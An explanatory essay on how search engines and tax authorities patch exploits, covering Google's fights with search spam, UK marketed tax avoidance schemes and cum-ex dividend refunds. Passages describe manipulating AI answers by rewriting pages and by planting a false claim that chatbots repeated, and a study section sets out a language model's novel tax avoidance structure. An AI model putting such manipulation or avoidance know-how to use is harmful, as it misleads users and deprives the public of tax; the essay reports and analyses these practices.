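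A search engine can't directly measure how useful a page is, so it relies on signs that usually go with usefulness. One is the text, such as whether the search terms appear in the headings. Another is links. When Google started in 1998, its main innovation was treating each link to a page as a recommendation, with more weight for links from pages that were themselves widely linked. The reputation of the whole site also matters. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that Google ranks mostly page by page but also uses some site-wide signals. A new page on a trusted newspaper's site can therefore rank well before anyone has linked to it.

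These signs are most reliable when nobody is trying to produce them. Once links raised rankings, site owners began to buy and swap them, and the number of links became a worse guide to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *‘It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen’* (Confino, 2024) quotes an estimate that search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of raising rankings, was worth $76 billion in 2023. Much of this work, such as writing clearer headings, is harmless, but some of it produces search spam, which offers visitors little despite ranking well.

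Google has two main kinds of patch. A ranking update changes the formula for every site and usually takes about two weeks to roll out. In a manual action, a human reviewer penalises a site or a section of it, and the owner gets a notice and can ask Google to reconsider. Google also has an automated spam system, SpamBrain, which demotes pages without notice (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining site reputation abuse*). An update can stop an exploit on millions of sites at once, but it also demotes some innocent ones. A manual action is more precise, but someone has to review each case.

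### Content farms and paid links

In April 2007, Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against search spam, publicly asked people to report sites that bought links. For the next five years Google relied largely on manual actions against them. One of the best-known came in February 2011, after The New York Times asked about the department store J. C. Penney. Thousands of links on unrelated sites had helped keep the store at the top of the results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, including the Christmas season. Nearly all of that time passed before Google detected the scheme. Once Google acted, the store fell from first place to 71st for one type of suitcase in about two hours.

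Google released Penguin, an update aimed at manipulative links, in April 2012. It affected about 3 per cent of English-language searches. Until 2016, Google ran Penguin only from time to time, so a site that had removed its bad links stayed demoted until the next run. The last gap between runs was nearly two years.

Content farms such as Demand Media exploited the text of pages. They looked for phrases that people often searched for and advertisers paid well for, then hired freelancers to write an article on each for around $15. Technology writers were complaining about the results by December 2009, and Google released its Panda update about 14 months later, in February 2011. To build Panda, Google asked people to rate websites on questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card. Engineers then looked for a formula that reproduced the ratings. Panda noticeably changed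 the results of almost 12 per cent of American searches.

The lag from public complaint to update was about 14 months for content farms and five years for paid links. The starting dates are rough, because people had complained about both earlier. Google could act on paid links one site at a time in the meantime, which may have made an update less urgent.

### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public record of the contest between search engines and spammers. It examines searches for product reviews, because many reviewers use affiliate links, which pay them a commission when a reader clicks through or buys something. A reviewer can therefore earn more from a higher ranking than from testing products properly.

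The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", using two public lists of product categories. They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a site that passes on Google's results. They did this first on August 24, 2022, then about every two weeks from October 26, 2022 to September 19, 2023, gathering 6.6 million results in all. DuckDuckGo's results were nearly the same as Bing's, so the study in effect compares Google with Bing.

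As a baseline, the researchers ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular web pages. ChatNoir ranks pages by their words alone. It scores a page higher the more often the page contains the search terms, giving rare terms more weight and adjusting for the page's length. The researchers also sorted the sites that appeared most often into types. They classed a site as spam if it had only product lists that looked machine-made, and as a review farm if it mass-produced weak reviews alongside some ordinary articles.

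| Search engine | Result pages with affiliate links | Spam, as a share of the most frequent sites | Review farms, as a share of the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Only 2.35 per cent of all pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links, but most pages in the collection weren't reviews, so ChatNoir's 18 per cent is a fairer comparison. According to the paper's abstract, the majority of all search results contain affiliate marketing, which doesn't match these figures. Elsewhere the researchers limit the claim to high-ranking product reviews.

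Higher-ranked pages had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive wording than lower-ranked ones. These averages cover millions of results, and the number of affiliate links on a single page is a weak predictor of its rank.

Bevendorff and colleagues note that spammers design their pages for the big search engines. If Google adopted ChatNoir's simple formula, spammers would start writing for that formula instead, so ChatNoir's cleaner results don't mean that Google should copy it.

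Spam sites in Google's results were usually short-lived. Some began as plausible review sites, then switched to mass-produced pages of product listings copied from Amazon. Others seem to have been ordinary sites that someone had bought or hijacked. Review farms and the more persistent spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a Google update, at least for a while.

Some of them would have vanished then by chance, because Google made eleven substantial updates in the 56 weeks of the study, and the two weeks after each update covered up to 40 per cent of that time. The timing of the largest drop is also uncertain. It followed updates in August and September 2022, but the researchers collected no results in the nine weeks between August 24 and October 26.

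Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the heaviest users of affiliate links by measuring the 95th percentile, the number of links that only 5 per cent of result pages exceeded. In Google's results it fell after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. In Bing's results it fell by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, but remained high. Microsoft publishes less about its updates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had cracked down on spammers or had benefited when Google's updates drove some of them out of business.

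The researchers favoured a repeating cycle, in which search engines and spammers take turns gaining ground, over a steady win for either side. Google and Bing both ended the year with fewer affiliate links on their heaviest pages, but affiliate pages recovered between updates. A steady trend in either direction would not explain both findings.

One year is a short time in which to tell a cycle from a slow improvement with setbacks. Google's tendency to rank pages with more affiliate links higher also weakened in the last two data collections. Before then, pages had about 0.20 more affiliate links for each position higher in the results, compared with 0.07 in those two collections. However, the vocabulary of result pages became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which the researchers took as a sign that text quality was not improving. This is weak evidence, because longer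 texts repeat more words even if they are well written.

Google objected that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the quality of its results for billions of other searches, Confino reports. It also pointed out that the study had found Google improving and doing better than its rivals. The objection limits how far the results apply, because commissions make spam unusually profitable in product reviews and the study gave a search for anvils as much weight as one for headphones. But it doesn't explain why affiliate pages kept coming back in the searches the researchers studied.

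A ranking update can also create an exploit. Between May and November 2023, Google changed its rankings to favour posts by ordinary people, such as answers on forums. By January 2024, spammers were putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites that the change had raised in the rankings, according to Lily Ray, an SEO executive whom Confino interviewed. Ray thought Google would fix the problem, but said "It just takes them time."

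### AI-written pages and AI answers

Bevendorff and colleagues made their first collection three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they expected AI-written text to make search spam worse. Google already had a rule against automatically generated pages, and Google (2020) had reported a rise in spam sites that used them. In March 2024, Google replaced this rule with one against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs write them. Google explained that it wasn't always clear whether a program alone had written a page. The new rule still applies when spammers have people edit AI drafts.

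Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web, but only about 14 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google. Both figures depend on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. If they are roughly right, Google was keeping most of this material out of its rankings, though AI-written articles may rank poorly simply because they attract fewer links. Google released another spam update in August 2026, and SEOFOMO (2026) summarises reports that it hit some sites mass-publishing AI-written pages.

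Search engines and chatbots also write their own answers from the pages they retrieve, and site owners are learning to influence those answers. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways of rewriting a page so that AI answers would use it more. Adding quotations, statistics and references increased the page's presence in the answers by up to 40 per cent, whereas repeating keywords, an old way to climb the rankings, did little. Readers may benefit if site owners add real statistics, but invented ones could increase a page's presence just as much.

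In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page took him about 20 minutes. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. The answers were easy to change because hardly any other page covered the subject. A spammer would find it harder to change an answer about mortgages, but could target products that few people have written about.

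### Renting out a site's reputation

The owner of a trusted site that took years to build can rent out a section of it to another company in a day. The tenant might fill the section with discount coupons or loan comparisons, which rank well because the site is trusted. Marketers call this "parasite SEO", and Google calls it site reputation abuse. Rijo cites one practitioner's estimate that placing a page costs from $600 to more than $2,000. If a page earned $50 a day in commissions (an invented figure), it would earn back a $1,000 fee in 20 days, and the tenant would lose money only if a penalty came sooner.

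Google took years to object to rented sections. In June 2019, Google analyst John Mueller said they were "not really spam". Search Engine Land's *Google is aware of sites hosted on another’s subdomain* reports that on August 14, Google said they did not break its guidelines but that it was improving its systems to recognise them as the practice grew. Within about two weeks, rented coupon sections on European and American sites were losing their rankings, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Digiday's *‘Google’s gonna Google’* describes the damage to publishers' coupon income, which had reached seven figures for some.

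That patch had failed by January 2024, when Ray was complaining about "SEO parasites" that leased space on big publishers' sites. There is no clear record of when rented sections began to rank well again, so the workaround time could have been up to about four years.

On March 5, 2024, Google announced a policy against the practice and gave site owners two months to comply. It began enforcing the policy manually on May 6, and Search Engine Land reported that coupon sections at CNN, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune stopped ranking almost immediately. Forbes and The Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs from search. Google said that automated enforcement would follow, but later held it back out of caution.

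The first version of the policy applied to outside content that the host published with little or no oversight. Hosts could defend a rented section by claiming to be involved in it, for example through a licensing deal or part-ownership of the tenant. Google removed this defence on November 19, 2024, about six months after the first penalties. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) makes outside content a violation if its purpose is to exploit the site's rankings, however closely the host supervises it.

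Google also tried to stop publishers from avoiding a penalty by moving the penalised section. Moving it to another part of the same site risked a wider penalty, and moving it to another established site could break the rule again. Moving it to a new domain was usually acceptable, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

The penalties reached Europe more than eight months after they reached the United States. Sites in Italy, Spain and other countries lost rankings around January 22, 2025, and German sites lost rankings within a week after that, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025).

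### Why Google withdrew the penalties in Europe

European publishers objected that Google was punishing an ordinary way of funding journalism. In a joint letter on ENPA's *Joint letters* page, four press associations complained that Google penalised sites for working with outside partners, regardless of editorial oversight or quality. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a publisher that dropped its outside coupon suppliers and brought the work in-house. Google still penalised it, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Publishers also feared for their freelancers, whom Google counts as third parties. Under Google's guidance, freelance work breaks the rule only if a site publishes it to exploit the site's rankings, but publishers couldn't tell how reviewers would judge that.

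Some critics also accused Google of acting in its own interest. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, said that Google had launched its own coupon services right after penalising its rivals.

A German media company, Meraki Group, complained to the European Commission in April 2025, and the Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on November 13. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give businesses fair and non-discriminatory access to their services. The Commission was concerned that the policy hit a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*. *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Commission suspected Google of applying the policy to news sites without justification.

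Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dishonest payday lender that pays a respected website to host its pages. Users think they are dealing with the website, and smaller sites that don't pay for placement lose visitors. Google also says that a German court dismissed a similar claim against its anti-spam policy and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

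Both sides had a point, because a coupon page can serve a newspaper's readers and exploit its reputation at the same time. Google's rule depends on why a publisher hosts a page, which a reviewer can only infer. While Google treated oversight as a sign of honest purpose, publishers could pretend to supervise their partners. When Google closed this workaround by no longer accepting oversight as a defence, publishers who really did supervise their partners lost their protection too, so the rule now covers more conduct that publishers consider legitimate.

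Google sent the Commission proposed changes in the spring of 2026. It faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global annual turnover if it lost the case. Google conceded on August 28, before the Commission had reached a decision. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) states that since August 30, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area. Google also lifted the earlier penalties there. Penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank well in Paris and badly in New York. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google's spam rules had differed by the searcher's location.

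Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of the EU's Digital Markets Act, warns that low-quality pages may again profit from the reputation of the sites that host them.

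Google's one remaining defence in Europe is to classify a section as separate from the rest of its site, so that over time a casino page on a medical site has to compete with other casino pages on its own merits. If this worked quickly and reliably, it would be a better patch than the penalties, because it would remove the ranking advantage the tenant pays for without punishing a coupon page good enough to rank by itself. But Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google's guidance that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals immediately. Google was already working on such systems in 2019 and still needed manual penalties five years later. Until the separation takes effect, a tenant on a European site can again earn money from the host's reputation.

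## Marketed tax avoidance schemes in the United Kingdom

Unlike Google, which can change its ranking rules at any time, a tax authority relies on laws that only a legislature can change. In the United Kingdom, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) can stop a tax exploit in two main ways. It can ask ministers to change the law, which has taken as little as eight days, or argue in court that the exploit never worked, which often takes years.

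### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary planning

Ordinary tax planning uses a relief as Parliament intended, for example by putting savings in a tax-free account. Evasion is illegal and involves fraud or concealment, such as deliberately leaving income off a tax return. Avoidance lies between the two. HMRC defines it as using tax law to get an advantage "that Parliament never intended" (National Audit Office, *Tax avoidance*, 2012). Avoidance is not a crime, but if a court finds that the law never gave the advantage, the user owes the tax with interest. Whether a scheme counts as avoidance or evasion can also take years to settle, as it did for cum-ex share trading, which German courts eventually treated as a crime.

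British courts once read tax law literally, and a 1936 ruling established that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. Since 1981, judges have looked at a chain of transactions as a whole and considered the purpose of the statute, but they must still infer that purpose mostly from its wording. In 2011, a judge reluctantly ruled for taxpayers who had received benefits he believed Parliament could not possibly have intended.

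A marketed scheme is designed and sold by a promoter for a fee. In one example from the National Audit Office, about 1,500 people, mainly contractors earning at least £50,000 a year, became employees of an offshore company. The company paid them the minimum wage and lent them the rest of their earnings interest-free. They owed tax on the wage and a small charge on the loans. If they never had to repay the loans, they received most of their pay almost untaxed.

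### The disclosure rules of 2004

HMRC used to learn about most schemes from users' tax returns, which arrived long after the promoter had started selling. The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules, known as DOTAS, came into force in August 2004 to give earlier warning. A promoter has to explain a new scheme to HMRC within five days of certain triggers, such as putting it on the market. HMRC gives the scheme a number, and the promoter passes it to clients, who put it on their tax returns. HMRC can then see what promoters are selling and who is buying it, but disclosure does not affect whether a scheme is valid.

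The rules can't cover everything that saves tax, or harmless reports would swamp HMRC. *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime* (Devereux, Freedman and Vella, 2012), a review that the National Audit Office commissioned from Oxford University, gives the example of a husband who transfers assets to his wife so that both can use their tax-free allowances for capital gains. The aim is to save tax, but Parliament deliberately allows it. Promoters therefore have to report a scheme only if a tax saving is one of its main benefits and it has one of several "hallmarks", such as a promoter's wish to keep it secret from HMRC.

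Promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes by the end of March 2012. The table, based on figures from Devereux and colleagues, shows how many they disclosed each year and how many disclosed schemes Parliament acted against.

| Year starting in spring | Schemes disclosed | Disclosed schemes that led to a change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008 | 130 | 40 |
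| 2009 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010 | 118 | 9 |

(The rows match only roughly, because the years in the last column start two months later and a change in the law may concern schemes from an earlier year.)

The fall in disclosures could mean that promoters were inventing fewer schemes, had stopped making precautionary reports of harmless ones, or were avoiding the disclosure rules. Devereux and colleagues conclude that such avoidance must explain part of the fall, since the government kept having to tighten the rules.

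The number of changes in the law fell even faster than the number of disclosures. HMRC said this was because earlier changes had closed many loopholes, so more of the new schemes failed under existing law and it could challenge them directly. If so, the quick changes in the law had worked, but HMRC had to deal with a growing share of the remaining schemes by challenging them, which was slower.

The National Audit Office counted 93 anti-avoidance changes to tax law since 2004, while the government said disclosures had informed around 60 changes. The 93 include some that HMRC might have sought without any disclosure.

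### The eight-day fix

On March 5, 2012, a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a series of transactions in a property business to create an artificial loss. Wealthy people could set this loss against their other income to reduce their tax. HMRC rated the scheme high-risk and advised ministers to change the law immediately. Ministers announced the change to Parliament on March 13. The legislation came later but took effect from that date.

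The repair therefore took eight days. It had no deployment lag, because the change applied to every taxpayer from the moment ministers announced it. Anyone who bought the scheme after March 13 could have known from the announcement that it would fail.

The exposure window was longer than eight days, because people had used the scheme before HMRC heard of it. HMRC estimated that this earlier use had put tens of millions of pounds at risk, and it had to pursue those users separately under the old law. When the National Audit Office reported the case eight months later, HMRC believed the fix had worked but thought it was too early to be certain.

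### The slow route through the courts

When HMRC thinks a scheme fails under existing law, it has to show this by investigating the people who used it. It usually has to wait for their tax returns, which can arrive more than 18 months after it identifies the scheme. A person who joined a scheme in May 2011, for example, could file the return for that year as late as January 2013. HMRC can demand information earlier, but only if it knows enough to make a specific request. It invited some users of the offshore loans to explain the scheme, and none came.

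HMRC then usually takes a few lead cases to a tribunal, hoping that the other users will accept the result. In July 2007, HMRC learned of a scheme that let employers pay staff through a trust. It opened enquiries in September 2008, began preparing a lead case in February 2011, and in 2012 expected a first hearing in 2013, after which the loser could appeal.

In August 2012 HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, with an estimated £10.2 billion of tax at stake. In a sample of 35,000, nearly two-thirds had been open for between one and five years, and the oldest dated from the early 1990s. HMRC had no figures on whether the total was rising or falling. Taxpayers reported using a scheme about 10,000 times a year. If each report had led to one case and the backlog had been stable, the average case would have taken about four years to close, by Little's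 law.

HMRC wins most of the avoidance cases that reach court, including 51 of the 60 decided between April 2010 and October 2012. Because HMRC chooses which cases to fight, this 85 per cent success rate doesn't show what share of all schemes were invalid. Even after HMRC wins, other users of a scheme may argue that their own arrangements were different. HMRC can ask the tribunal to bind other cases to the result, but only if they are similar enough.

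Delay made schemes attractive because a user kept the disputed money during the investigation and owed it, with interest, only after losing. Many promoters included a contribution to a legal defence fund in their fees. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of taxpayers reporting the use of employee trusts each year rose from 73 to 1,606, although HMRC was investigating such schemes throughout.

Unlike most changes in the law, a court ruling establishes what the law meant all along, so HMRC can collect tax from people who used the scheme years earlier. A new statute normally stops only later use, and Devereux and colleagues warn that it can suggest similar schemes were valid until Parliament acted. HMRC sometimes challenges past use in court while Parliament changes the law to stop future use.

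### How promoters responded

Promoters often redesigned a scheme as soon as the law changed. Partnership loss schemes gave members a loss larger than the money they put in, for instance by moving borrowed money in a circle. The first laws against them dealt with a tax relief for films, and later ones restricted relief for anyone who took no active part in the business. By 2012 HMRC had identified 82 variants. After another change in March 2007, promoters turned to schemes that created interest deductions, which soon put an estimated £1.1 billion of tax at risk.

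Narrow amendments closed one loophole at a time and made tax law longer, which gave promoters more wording to exploit. HMRC therefore began to ask for laws based on broad principles. Legislation in 2011 on "disguised remuneration" covered payments to employees through third parties in general, including loans from trusts and offshore companies. Disguised remuneration schemes still made up most of the market in 2022–23. HMRC and the courts agree that these schemes don't work, but people still buy them, so promoters can keep profiting from an exploit after the law has patched it.

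Promoters also worked around the disclosure rules. A promoter with a "reasonable excuse" for not disclosing a scheme owed no penalty, and a lawyer's opinion that the rules did not apply could count as one. From September 2007 to 2012, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose, and in most it concluded that the promoter had complied. It had secured only 11 penalties, each of £5,000, since the rules began. The head of HMRC's anti-avoidance group told a House of Lords committee that people were "applying their ingenuity to getting round the disclosure requirement". HMRC also estimated that in 2007 up to 40 per cent of scheme users left the scheme's number off their returns.

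The large accountancy firms pulled back from selling schemes. Tax practitioners told the National Audit Office that small specialists, known as "tax boutiques", were selling a growing share of them, and disclosure records supported this. The rules had more effect on the large firms, which were more willing to follow them because they had other clients and a reputation to lose, whereas some boutiques sold little except avoidance.

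### Why nobody can check the £12.5 billion

In July 2012 a Treasury minister said that the disclosure rules had "closed off" £12.5 billion in avoidance opportunities. Devereux and colleagues could not establish what the figure represented. An earlier government document suggested that it was the tax saved by blocking future use of the disclosed schemes. That amount depends on how many people would otherwise have bought them.

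Suppose that 100 people have each used a scheme to avoid £100,000 in tax when Parliament blocks it. If officials assume that another 1,000 would have joined, they can claim to have prevented the loss of £100 million in tax. But if 600 of those 1,000 buy a variant that works just as well, the change in the law has saved only £40 million. Nobody can observe how many people would have joined, and HMRC had not published its assumptions.

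In December 2009 the government credited 49 measures with closing off more than £12 billion in tax avoidance. By July 2012 there were 60 measures, but the total was still only about £12.5 billion. Either the last 11 measures dealt with much smaller schemes or nobody had properly updated the estimate.

In its own 2009 evaluation, HMRC used a narrower measure, the extra revenue it had collected because of disclosures. It estimated this at between £225 million and £650 million a year.

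### Broader rules and payment up front

In 2013 Parliament introduced a general anti-abuse rule, which lets HMRC cancel the tax advantage of an abusive scheme even if the scheme complies with the wording of every specific law. A scheme counts as abusive if nobody could reasonably regard using it as a reasonable course of action. HMRC must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. The rule is a structural fix because it covers schemes that nobody has invented yet.

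The test is deliberately narrow. The barrister Graham Aaronson, whose independent review proposed it, advised against a broader rule that would catch all avoidance. A broad rule would leave fewer gaps but make it harder for ordinary businesses to know in advance how much tax they owed. Devereux and colleagues expected the narrower rule to reduce the need for specific amendments only if judges gave it full effect and HMRC was prepared to rely on it.

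Since 2014 HMRC has also been able to make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax up front, refundable if they win in court. This removes the benefit of delay without making the courts any faster. But the rule gave promoters another reason to hide their schemes, since disclosure could cost their clients money immediately. A 2021 law made it easier for HMRC to register schemes that promoters had not disclosed, and by the end of 2024 HMRC had registered 48 of them, according to its *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025).

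### Taxing past schemes

A retrospective law would remove the profit from using a scheme before it is banned, but Devereux and colleagues expected governments to use such laws only in exceptional circumstances. Taxpayers can't follow a rule that does not yet exist, and businesses plan around current law.

The loan charge is the best-known British attempt to tax past use of avoidance schemes. A 2017 law taxed disguised remuneration loans that were still outstanding in April 2019, even if they had been made as early as 1999. HMRC argued that the money had always been taxable income and that borrowers had three years' notice to repay or settle. Critics replied that the charge reopened years for which HMRC had missed its deadlines to ask for more tax. It also added many years of loans to a single year's income, which could push people into higher tax bands. Many users were contractors who had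 trusted an adviser's assurance that the scheme was legal, and the promoters kept their fees.

The government asked Amyas Morse, who had headed the National Audit Office when it published its 2012 report, to review the charge. After the review, the government exempted loans made before December 9, 2010, the date it announced the disguised remuneration law. The dispute continued. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the Finance Bill of 2025–26 gave the Treasury power to set up a new settlement scheme for people who had still not paid. HMRC had let the schemes run for so long that many users could not afford to pay once it acted.

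### Stop notices and replacement companies

In 2021 HMRC gained the power to issue stop notices, which order a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme. Ignoring one became a crime in 2024. By the end of that year HMRC had issued 21 penalties, totalling over £41 million, for breaches of these notices. It had also publicly named 135 schemes and 129 promoters.

Promoters got round the notices by closing one company and selling a similar scheme through another with different directors. In a typical example that HMRC describes, a promoter with over 1,000 clients receives a notice, and more than 900 of them reappear in a similar scheme run by a second company. HMRC believes the same person controls both companies but can't prove it, so it has to gather evidence for a new notice, which takes four months. During that time, the second company earns about £1 million a month in fees and the government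 loses £2 million a month in tax. Once the second notice arrives, the business moves to a third company.

A stop notice was thus a point fix aimed at one company, and the promoter could easily set up another. By the time HMRC had stopped the second company, the promoter had earned £4 million and the government had lost £8 million. Neidle, a tax lawyer who investigates avoidance schemes, confirms in *Criminalising tax avoidance* (2025) that fees of £1 million a month are realistic. He also reports that promoters rarely pay their penalties. A tribunal approved a £1 million penalty for failing to disclose a scheme called Hyrax, but HMRC recovered nothing.

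Neidle found that none of the schemes he investigated had legal merit and that the promoters had disclosed none of them. He therefore proposed making non-disclosure a crime, and the government included the offence in draft legislation in July 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. By October Neidle had changed his mind, because the tribunal had needed 56 pages to dismiss Hyrax's poor arguments and he feared that similar arguments would easily create reasonable doubt in a jury. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025), which set out the government's plans in November, no longer included the offence.

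Those plans banned all promoters from selling schemes with no realistic prospect of success. They also let HMRC ban further types of scheme by regulation, so it no longer had to link each new company to the previous one. HMRC could order banks, insurers and social media companies to stop serving a promoter who broke a ban. The measures became law when the Finance Act received royal assent on March 18, 2026 (ICAEW, *The Finance Act*). Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that since then HMRC has also been able to impose penalties for non-disclosure without first going to a tribunal.

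Cutting a promoter off from its bank resembles the campaign against spammers' merchant accounts, which took longer to replace than web domains. ICAEW's *Finance (No.2) Bill 2025-26 Clauses 163* (2026) supports the aim but expects most businesses that receive such orders to have been unknowingly helping a promoter. Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* warned that the draft law could also deter advisers from giving legitimate advice on complex areas of tax.

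HMRC expected the measures to have a "negligible" effect on revenue in every year to 2030–31, although it gave an example in which a single promoter could cost the government £24 million a year. HMRC therefore either doubted that the measures would permanently close many such businesses or could not estimate how much tax the measures would raise.

### How much avoidance remains

HMRC estimates that marketed schemes sold to individuals cost about £0.5 billion a year, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06, but rates the uncertainty as "very high". The total gap between the tax due and the tax paid was £59.2 billion in 2024–25, or 6.4 per cent of the tax due (HMRC, 2026), so these schemes probably account for about 1 per cent of the gap.

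Most of the fall in the loss seems to have happened years ago. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* already put the loss at £0.4 billion and counted about 31,000 individual users, around two-thirds of whom had used a scheme before. In 2022–23 there were about 36,000 users. ICAEW reported that HMRC counted 20 to 30 promoters behind most schemes in 2022, and HMRC gave the same range in 2025. The new powers had not visibly reduced the number of promoters, although some of the promoters counted in 2025 may have been new.

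The typical user has changed more than these totals show. In 2012, partnership loss schemes with 14,000 users put £3.5 billion at risk over several tax years, or £250,000 per user. The latest figures work out to a loss of about £14,000 per user in a year. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* describes the same shift, from wealthy investors in films and gold bullion to a wider market that boutique promoters reach online.

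HMRC now detects many scheme users sooner because it no longer has to wait for their tax returns. Employers report pay to HMRC each time they pay staff, and HMRC uses these reports to identify people who may have joined a scheme and write to them within two months. A warned user can leave before building up a large tax bill, but the promoter can go on selling to others.

### Using AI to find loopholes first

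Tax authorities could avoid much of this delay by finding loopholes before promoters do. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes *Shelter Check*, a proposed AI system meant to let researchers, legislators, courts and the US Internal Revenue Service find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested how well language models could devise tax avoidance strategies. They reconstructed 36 known American strategies, mostly from an IRS list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each one took a tax expert at least nine hours. They gave two models the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and the strategy's goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, compared with seven from Anthropic's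 Claude 3.5.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, and one gains $100 while the other loses $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss for tax purposes. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent, and the fund closes the winning bet, which gives the taxpayer a gain of only $10. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $80, although the fund has lost nothing. An existing law restricts such paired bets, but the strategy avoids it because the fund closes both bets in the same tax year.

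The models were worse at telling good strategies from bad ones. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could not work, and rewrote these steps until none of the three main models in this test called the result correct. The models still judged between 12 and 20 of the broken strategies to be at least potentially viable. Their marks for strategies written by other models agreed poorly with the expert's. A tax authority that used such a system would get many false alarms, and each would take hours of an expensive lawyer's time.

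The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. Promoters can use the same models. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping promoters.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translated tax rules into a formal model and let simulated taxpayers search it for profitable sequences of actions. A program can check a strategy in such a model exactly, but someone first has to translate the law into code, which takes a lot of work even for a few sections.

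According to Tax Journal, HMRC already uses AI to help staff choose whom to investigate and analyse large numbers of documents, and credits it with protecting £10 billion of tax in 2025–26. Such tools may suit Britain's current problem better than a search for loopholes, because most schemes on the British market already fail under existing law. A system like *Shelter Check* could help Parliament close a real gap in the law before anyone sells a scheme that exploits it.

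## Dividend tax refunds in Germany and Denmark

In December 2002, the German banks' trade association warned the finance ministry about share trades that could produce false tax refunds, but the trades continued until 2012. Denmark discovered similar trades in 2015, stopped paying refunds, and introduced new rules about seven months later. By comparison, British ministers once blocked a tax scheme eight days after hearing of it.

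A company that pays a dividend usually has to withhold part of it and send that part to the state as tax. The shareholder's bank issues a certificate for the tax, and some shareholders, such as domestic banks, can use the certificate to get the money back. Many foreign investors can reclaim only part of the tax or none.

### One tax payment and two refunds

*Tax Robbery Incorporated* (Liste, 2022) explains cum-ex trades (from the Latin for "with" and "without", referring to the dividend) using three investors. An owner holds shares worth €15 million, on which the company is about to pay a €500,000 dividend. The day before, a buyer purchases the same number of shares for €15 million from a short seller, someone who sells shares before having them. The company then withholds €125,000 of the dividend for the state, and the owner gets the remaining €375,000 and a certificate for the €125,000.

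The shares are now worth €14.5 million. The short seller buys them from the owner at that price and delivers them to the buyer. Because the buyer paid for shares that came with a dividend, the short seller also pays the buyer €375,000 in compensation, equal to the dividend after tax. The buyer's bank treats this payment like a real dividend and issues a second certificate for €125,000. The buyer then sells the shares back to the owner for €14.5 million.

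If the owner and the buyer both claim refunds, the state receives €125,000 and pays out €250,000. The owner has the full dividend and the buyer breaks even. The short seller took in €15 million and paid out €14.875 million, so the €125,000 the state loses becomes the short seller's profit. Buettner and colleagues, summarising their research for VoxEU, conclude that the short seller had to share this profit to make the trade worthwhile for the buyer. They therefore regard cum-ex as collusion to commit fraud rather than ordinary traders finding a loophole by chance.

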